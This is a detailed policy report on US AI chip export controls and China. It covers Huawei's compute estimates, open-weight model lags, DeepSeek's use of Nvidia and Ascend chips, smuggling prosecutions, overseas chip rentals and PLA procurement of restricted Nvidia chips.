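A comparison of the largest sites mainly indicates how big a model one developer could train in one place. It is less informative about the two countries as a whole. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but China could spread a lot of chips over many smaller data centres. Cottier and Bye also attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls, a claim that cannot be tested with satellite images.

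H100-equivalents reflect a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory speed or software, so they are an incomplete measure of performance. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to open in early 2028 and to add 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts. That is about 3.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 in the buildings now running. The increase does not necessarily mean that Huawei's chips are getting worse, because the building will probably hold Ascend 950DTs, which are slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic but have faster memory. Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips in 2025 as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

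Huawei's sales are a starting point for estimating China's total computing power. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye used. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, which contains two 910B dies, these chips are equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch AI data that put worldwide sales since 2022 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is less than 5%.

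That figure excludes all Nvidia chips in China and all chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The same analysis estimates the rented chips at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Adding them to Huawei's would give Chinese companies between 8% and 50% of the world's AI computing power. These are outer limits, but they show that rented chips are a much larger source of error than anything in the satellite method.

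Most published ratios imply a share near the bottom of that range. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put US capacity at roughly ten times China's. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, put it at roughly seven times in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026). The two estimates may count different things, so the lower figure does not prove that China is catching up.

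The controls are only part of the reason for the gap. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Kyle Chan blamed both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent approximately $80 billion in 2025, more than four times as much. The controls could still have caused some of that difference, because Alibaba has less reason to raise money for chips it cannot buy.

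### Measuring the distance between models

Researchers measure how far a model lags by checking when a leading model first scored as high on the same set of tests. They mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly compares China with the United States.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open-weight models trailed the most advanced models on December 3, 2026. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

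Other tests show longer lags. The table adds results from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, which combined 17 benchmarks.

| Who measured | What they tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
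| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Assembling furniture from photos, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the performance of open-weight models. When the questions are public, developers can practise on them or accidentally include them in the training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so the longer lag is probably more accurate for tasks a model has not seen. The cybersecurity results matter more than the general ones for a control with a military purpose, and they show a lag about twice as long as Raschka's.

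Old tests can also understate the gap between models. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a weaker model can score within a few points of them even if it is much worse at harder work. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each.

The choice of date can reverse the result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Both findings can be right, because R1 was much better than V3 at problems that need long reasoning. But an assessor who looked at only one of those months would have been misled.

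Something similar happened in the autumn of 2026. American companies released one flagship model after another while Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper ones, until Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in late October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Artificial Analysis expected the model to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists its score as 55, ahead of three American flagships at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The average gap over a year would be a better guide than the gap on any one day.

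### Unreleased models and the capacity to serve users

Outsiders can test only the models that companies have released, and the leading American labs have stronger unreleased ones. For example, an American lab might finish a model four months before releasing it, while a Chinese lab waits one month. If the Chinese model is released three months after the American one, the real lag is six months. The Chinese lab may also have a stronger unreleased model, so comparing released models could either understate or overstate the American lead.

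An unreleased model matters most if its developer uses it to speed up research. Outsiders have had little success measuring this. METR, a group that tests AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic to write *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

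The companies have begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, which does not depend on benchmarks. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before its developers teach it to solve problems or follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures over time, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) followed with Anthropic's. INR could calculate the loss of a downloadable Chinese model on a text of its choice, but it would need the American companies' help to do the same for their models.

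Two countries can get very different value from equally good models, and benchmarks would not show the difference. RAND's analysis compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the computing power can put roughly ten times as many of them to work, including on AI research.

Chinese companies can get around part of this limit abroad by releasing their models for download. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure helps those models spread. This helps Moonshot win users overseas but does not give Chinese researchers more chips for their own experiments.

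### Why the model gap is smaller than the hardware gap

Better algorithms are probably the main reason. Kaplan writes that they account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. This finding is more credible because it does not obviously help Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls.

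China has enough hardware for training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The three working buildings at Horinger could in theory do 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If engineers got 30% of that speed in practice, the run would take about 24 days. If they used 16-bit numbers, which halve the theoretical speed, and got only 20% of it, the run would take about ten weeks. They would have to devote all three buildings to the job and get the chips to work together, which is hard.

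Before the final training run, though, researchers need many experiments to find out what to train, and most of them fail. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage may therefore hurt Chinese developers mainly by reducing how many ideas they can try.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need only a sixth of the computing power to match the previous year's results. Epoch AI estimates statistically how much algorithms and computing power each contributed to progress, using the trend in benchmark scores and data on the computing power used in training. If outsiders have overestimated that computing power by more for recent models than for older ones, as Kaplan's figures might imply, this method underestimates the contribution of algorithms.

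If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer can quickly make up for having fewer chips. A Chinese developer with a seventh of its American rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in about 13 months with the chips it already has, provided it learns of every new method at once. If its computing power also doubled every year, it would need nine months. This is the same calculation used earlier for the delay from a chip shortage, except that better algorithms shorten the doubling time.

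A sevenfold shortage of computing power would therefore produce a lag of about nine months, which fits the results on private benchmarks. Something else must explain why the lag on public tests is only three or four months.

One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves it much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. A developer that relied on distillation would stay a few months behind the leader however many chips the leader had, because its lag would mostly reflect how long copying takes. Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, Fedasiuk (2026) argued in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* for cutting off such shortcuts.

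Moonshot denies that K3 was a copy and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. She Zongming adds that the company improved on K3 even after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, which is some evidence of independent ability. But Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers collected from their models before then, so the models of 2027 will be a better test. Whatever the extent of distillation, INR should not count it against the chip controls, which were never meant to stop it.

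Chinese developers also benefit from chips bought earlier. The A800s, H800s and H20s already in Chinese data centres will run for years, and controls on sales affect only how fast that stock grows. Huawei, whose output Epoch AI estimates at about 4% of Nvidia's, can add little to it. The Institute for Progress, whose figures David Feith cites, puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 1–2% of America's.

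Suppose China has a seventh of America's computing power, US computing power doubles every year, and China adds only a twenty-fifth of what America adds. The gap would grow from 7 times to 11 times after one year and 15 times after two. Imports, smuggling and rented chips would slow that growth. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

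Changes in chip supply affect models after a delay. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and had the first building running in June 2025. Developers then need months to train and test a model. The Chinese models of late 2026 therefore provide little evidence about the effect of lacking the chips that China failed to get in 2026.

There are signs that the gap may already be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of the export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be difficult to say which measure was responsible, because the new rule on overseas data centres and the companies' tougher defences against distillation arrived within a few months of each other.

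### DeepSeek, from the H800 to the Ascend 950

DeepSeek has used both the chips that BIS initially allowed and the ones Huawei developed to replace them. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost less than $6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips.

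The engineers designed V3 around the H800's main weakness, its slow links. They wrote software that let the chips keep calculating while data travelled between them. For each piece of text, V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and move faster. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

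Critics of the controls see this as proof that the shortage made Chinese engineers more inventive. It probably had some effect, since nobody would work so hard to get around slow links unless they had to. But most of these techniques save money on any chip, so DeepSeek had good reason to use them anyway. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

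The move to Huawei's chips was slow. According to the Financial Times's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025), DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference (running finished models).

By December 2026, DeepSeek had made real progress on inference with Huawei chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled "substantial" live traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of its lighter models. DeepSeek did not quantify that traffic, and its announcement covered inference, not training. But it also published working software for the 950 that other companies can now use, and weak software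 has been one of the main reasons to avoid Huawei.

Chinese developers have made bolder claims about training. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That is more than 20 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, so they should have provided enough raw speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as still unverified, along with detailed remarks about Huawei's systems from a leaked transcript attributed to Liang. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says more cautiously that Chinese chips run popular models and are beginning to power training.

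Other Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could spend huge amounts on research. A shortage could explain the run of small models that Chinese companies released between July and October, but so could the crackdown on distillation.

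In August 2025, however, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei wants to sell chips, but model developers may also have reasons to talk about a shortage, such as explaining a disappointing model or asking for government support. The developers' complaints are more convincing because they match DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips after trying Huawei's.

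### How each side reads the two gaps

Supporters of the controls think the hardware gap is the one that will matter. Anthropic argues that the United States can secure a commanding lead by 2028 if it tightens the chip controls and stops distillation, and that China will otherwise stay close to the frontier. On this view, the model gap is small because of loopholes and delay. But supporters can explain any small gap this way, which weakens the argument. It would be more persuasive if they named a date by which the gap should have widened.

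Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. He and his allies expect them to speed up China's move to its own chips. The DeepSeek case supports this view, since the company probably would not have adapted its software to the Ascend if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. But Huang and his allies also need to show that Chinese chips will make up for the lost imports, and so far Huawei produces far too few. Anthropic and Nvidia both have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

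Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) quantifies the disagreement by forecasting how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. The table compares its forecasts under a looser policy, in which Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers, with those under strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
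|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the gap in 2030 would, at worst, be fivefold on these forecasts, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. But China would by then have a much stronger chip industry, and American companies would have lost years of sales.

How much the gap matters before 2030 depends on whether AI will soon be able to build its own successors, which Rhodium Group sees as the central question in the dispute. If AI can do this within a year or two, the country with the most chips could run the most AI systems doing research, and a lag of a few months between Chinese and American models could grow quickly. If progress stays gradual, Chinese developers can keep catching up with each American model a few months after its release, as they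 did for most of 2025 and 2026.

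## Smuggling and overseas cloud access: cases and estimates

Chinese developers have gained access to restricted Nvidia chips in two main ways that China's import records don't show. Smugglers bring chips into China, which is a crime under US law. Cloud companies abroad rent chips to Chinese customers, which was generally legal until November 2026. Prosecutors have described individual smuggling schemes in detail, but estimates of the total depend heavily on how much smuggling prosecutors are assumed to miss. Rented chips probably add more computing power than smuggled ones.

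### The prosecutions

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

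The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, and the $510 million covers only a few weeks of deliveries to China. If the allegations are true, the amount that reached China is between the two. The defendants also allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas for Super Micro's auditors to count, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who counted machines could therefore have missed that the real servers were already in China.

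The table adds three smaller cases. The Justice Department announced two in late 2025, and the third comes from its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

| Announced | Defendants | Goods | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Four people, in a Florida court | 400 A100s sent in two shipments; agents stopped two more shipments | Conspiracy and smuggling charges |
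| December 2025 | Alan Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Both pleaded guilty |
| March 2026 | Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Millions of dollars' worth of chips that they allegedly tried to buy | Conspiracy charges |
| March and December 2026 | Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shuwei Shao | $2.5 billion worth of servers bought, at least $510 million worth allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |

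An assessor can't simply add up these figures, because they mix chips that reached China with chips that defendants bought, tried to export or only tried to buy. The guilty pleas are the firmest evidence, but Hsu's covers attempted as well as completed exports, and Sun's does not establish what Liaw did.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Prosecutors added Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the Super Micro case on December 8, 2026. They allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, and for Megaspeed's customers, then arranged for the servers to go to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. He faces three conspiracy charges with a combined maximum sentence of 30 years (Scribner,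 *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has systems for complying with export controls. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it cut off Megaspeed in February 2025, according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

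According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed could legally rent out chips from data centres outside China, so this figure does not measure smuggling. Investigators would have to locate the servers to find out how many, if any, Megaspeed diverted. The $4.6 billion may overlap with the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case.

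Five days before the new indictment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. At the hearing he accepted that "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He argued that Nvidia could do little about it because the leaks probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

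Huang's denials were mostly about what Nvidia believed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert" them. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Belief matters legally because a "knowledge" standard limits companies' liability for what happens to their exports, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but it is weak evidence of where the chips went. Nvidia had at some point put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. In early December, it also told regulators that its quarterly report would be late, partly because it was examining possible export control violations.

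The hearing helped advance export control bills that had been before Congress for months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House had included three of them in its final version of the annual defence policy bill. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

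### From detected cases to a total

The simplest way to estimate total smuggling is to divide the number of chips that investigators have found by the share they are likely to have found:

**total smuggled = chips found ÷ detection rate**

If servers cost $50,000 per AI chip, the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case would contain about 10,000 chips. The table shows how many chips smugglers would have moved in total if investigators had found only those.

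| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 |
| 20% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 |
| 2% | 500,000 |

Nobody knows the detection rate, and a small error in it changes the estimate of smuggled chips most when the rate is low. Assuming a rate of 2% instead of 5% raises the estimate by 300,000 chips, while assuming 20% instead of 50% raises it by only 30,000.

A single detection rate is also unrealistic, because large schemes involve more people, money and paperwork and are probably easier to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators find one scheme with 10,000 chips and ten schemes with 100 chips each. If they catch half of the large schemes and 5% of the small ones, smugglers moved about 40,000 chips in total. An assessor who applied a 10% rate to everything would estimate 110,000.

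In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a widely cited estimate of chip smuggling by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist. They started from reported smuggling, adjusted for unreported smuggling, and used ranges for the quantities they did not know. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, meaning they thought the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower. The range is so wide that quoting the median alone would be misleading.

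One way to estimate the detection rate is to compare two separate lists of cases. Suppose journalists have identified 12 smuggling networks and prosecutors have identified 10, with four networks on both lists. Prosecutors have found a third of the networks that journalists know about. If their 10 cases are also a third of all networks, there are about 30 in total. This method assumes that the two groups search independently, but prosecutors read the news and journalists read indictments. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

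*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The buyers included universities. Such records can reveal deals that prosecutors missed, though careful buyers may leave no record. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, and the Chip Security Act, another of the bills in the defence package, is meant to make chips easier to trace. Location data from a large, random sample of chips would be much better evidence than court cases, because the sample would include chips that nobody had suspected of being smuggled.

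In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably" make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also co-wrote the CNAS study, so his estimate is not an independent check on it. The estimate can't be compared directly with the figure of 140,000 either, because it includes rented chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, can buy Nvidia chips, install them in a local data centre and sell time on them to a developer in Beijing. The developer uploads its data, trains a model and downloads the result. A rented chip abroad is about as useful for training as one in China, although the developer has to trust a foreign company with its data and can lose access at short notice.

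The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals, but BIS never enforced it. In the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a US agency began to map how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider could meet this requirement and still earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

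BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply data centres that provide Chinese companies with the computing power of more than about 760 H100s. With 750 chips, just under that limit, DeepSeek would have needed about five months for the final training run of its V3 model. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough unlicensed computing power for research and for running models, but far too little to train a frontier model quickly.

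It is too early to measure the rule's effect, because the grace period for existing data centres runs until mid-February 2027. A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips because they feared new limits on remote use. Like the stockpiling of chipmaking machines before earlier controls, this rush could make rentals look unusually high in late 2026 and exaggerate any later fall.

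Sales records miss rentals because they list a chip's buyer and destination, but not its user. In Nvidia's accounts and in customs data, a chip that a Malaysian company rents to a Chinese developer looks the same as one it rents to a Malaysian bank or one that someone later smuggles out of Malaysia. Chips rented out in the United States never appear in export records, and Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres there. A buyer's address can also obscure Chinese ownership. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

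To measure rentals, INR would need cloud companies' billing records and the names of the companies behind each account. It would also have to count hours of use, because a data centre can switch its chips from one customer to another. If a data centre with 10,000 chips sells 60% of its computing time to Chinese companies, it gives them the equivalent of 6,000 chips.

Smuggling and legal rentals need different remedies. Better enforcement can reduce smuggling, but legal rentals will continue until the government changes the rules or refuses licences. Politicians often treat the two as one problem. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), for example, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and "remote access workarounds" together as ways to evade or violate the controls.

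### How much diversion would defeat the controls

Smuggling may have added nearly as much computing power to China in 2024 as legal imports did. The table uses the CNAS range, counting "several hundred thousand" as 300,000, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's shipments. It assumes all legal imports were H20s and all smuggled chips were H100s. The second assumption somewhat overstates the computing power smuggled, because some of the chips were older A100s.

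| Source of chips in 2024 | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei | 507,000 | 190,000 |
| Smuggling, low estimate | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Smuggling, median | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Smuggling, high estimate | 300,000 | 300,000 |

Smuggled chips would make up 3% of the computing power from these three sources on the low estimate, 29% on the median and 47% on the high. If the median estimate is right, smuggling seriously weakened the controls that year. Diversion mattered even more if it includes the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei.

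Replacing everything the controls withhold would be much harder. Suppose that, without controls, Chinese buyers would have taken a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026. Their share would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that output. Huawei's production covers about 0.9 million, which leaves a shortfall of 3.7 million, or about 1.5 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. At $50,000 a chip, smugglers would have to move about $74 billion worth of servers in a year, 30 times the value of all purchases in the Super Micro case. Smuggling 140,000 B300s would cover about 9% of the shortfall. Legal sales of the H200 would reduce the shortfall.

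The median estimate is 140,000 smuggled chips, enough to fill 68 clusters like the one DeepSeek used to train V3. That couldn't supply the whole Chinese AI industry, but it could give one or two favoured developers very large clusters. Much less smuggling could still defeat some of the government's aims, because even if investigators stopped 99% of the trade, enough chips would get through for a weapons laboratory.

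Smuggling is also evidence that the controls have some effect, since people would not risk prison to supply chips that Chinese companies could easily buy legally or replace. Critics can fairly respond that buyers who pay smugglers a higher price still get the chips.

Rentals could fill much more of the shortfall. The lowest rental estimate, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is about a fifth of the 3.7 million shortfall, and the highest, 9 million, is more than twice the shortfall. The comparison is rough because the rental estimates count chips that Chinese companies use at one time, including older ones, while the shortfall is for a single year.

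If Grunewald is right and smuggled and rented chips make up, say, 45% of China's computing power, losing all of them would set China back about nine months, assuming that power doubles every ten months. The United States could cut off access to the rented chips fairly quickly by refusing licences, because the chips are outside China and their owners want to keep buying from Nvidia. Chips already smuggled into China will keep working there for years.

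## Chinese military and surveillance use: procurement records and intelligence

The controls were originally meant to keep advanced chips from China's security agencies and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Most of the public evidence on whether they have done so comes from purchasing notices that Chinese military units, universities and state companies post online. These notices leave little doubt that buyers with military ties still get restricted Nvidia chips, but they are much less useful for judging how many chips the PLA has or whether a shortage has delayed any weapon.

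### What the purchasing notices contain

A military unit that wants a computer with a particular chip may publish a request describing it, and later an award notice naming the winning supplier. The request proves only that the unit wanted the chip. The award is better evidence that the unit obtained it, though the supplier may still fail to deliver.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* provides the best baseline from before the controls. It examines 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and identifies 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers. At eight chips to a server, 97 chips would fill about 12 servers. The PLA probably had many more, since it often buys finished AI systems from companies and universities, and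 those contracts need not mention the chips inside.

Several researchers have since searched later records. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) covers purchases before and after the October 2022 rule. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) uses records from WireScreen, a business intelligence firm. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on CSET's continuing work, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers universities and research institutes.

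| Study | Records | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 66,000 purchases, 2020 | 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs |
| Datenna | Military purchases since 2020 | No significant fall in AI chips after 2022 |
| Costello | More than 3,800 military and government records | About 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia chips |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related PLA documents, 2023–2026 | Hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware |
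| C4ADS | Contracts, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million |

The figure of 500 attempts between 2019 and 2025 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is about 13% of WireScreen's records, but those records cover only high-end chips and computing, so the share of all military purchases would be far lower. CSET's 24 contracts were less than 0.04% of its sample. The two percentages can't show a rise because the researchers chose their records so differently.

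Datenna comes closest to measuring a change after 2022, and its finding reflects poorly on the controls. But Datenna counted AI chips in general, including "NPUs", a term that Huawei uses for its Ascend processors. Chinese chips may therefore have replaced some American ones without changing the total. The PLA's demand for AI was also growing, so it might have bought more chips if there had been no controls.

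Costello concluded that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not cut off the PLA. He traced a network of 374 companies and other organisations and found that military buyers in it increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing. Suppliers often hid American processors inside servers that the records described as "domestic", so a search for Nvidia's name would miss them.

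### Nvidia chips and Chinese models since 2025

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, that the university bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000). It also signed five contracts that year to rent computing from Chinese companies, covering 16 H200s, 8 A800s and at least 32 A100s.

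The university's management school, which is unlikely to do weapons research, bought the two H200s. The rentals look more relevant. The cybersecurity school wanted its H200s for adapting AI models, and another institute wanted at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers need such simulations to design missiles, as well as bridges and airliners.

One of the cybersecurity school's contracts cost 441,700 yuan, or about $62,000, for access to eight H200s for seven months. If the school had the chips to itself, it paid about $1.50 per chip-hour, less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed for the weaker H800 in 2024. A sanctioned university that can rent H200s at that price is not very short of computing power. However, the university paid about $61,000 for each H200 it bought, and an owner charging $1.50 an hour would need more than four years to earn that back. The school may therefore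 have shared the servers with other customers, in which case it paid more than $1.50 per chip-hour.

Baptista could not establish where the chips came from. BIS has allowed some H200 sales to China since January 2026, though not to organisations on the Entity List. A licensed buyer might therefore have resold the two chips, or smugglers might have brought them in, and each explanation calls for a different remedy.

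Other buyers with military ties have made similar purchases. Beihang University, which works on military aviation and space programmes, bought four A800s in April 2026. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes purchases of Nvidia products by a supercomputing centre under US sanctions. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that some of Nvidia's official partner companies had won contracts from defence universities, subsidiaries of large weapons makers and a PLA unit. The contracts averaged about $250,000. The Wire China could not confirm that each one included Nvidia products.

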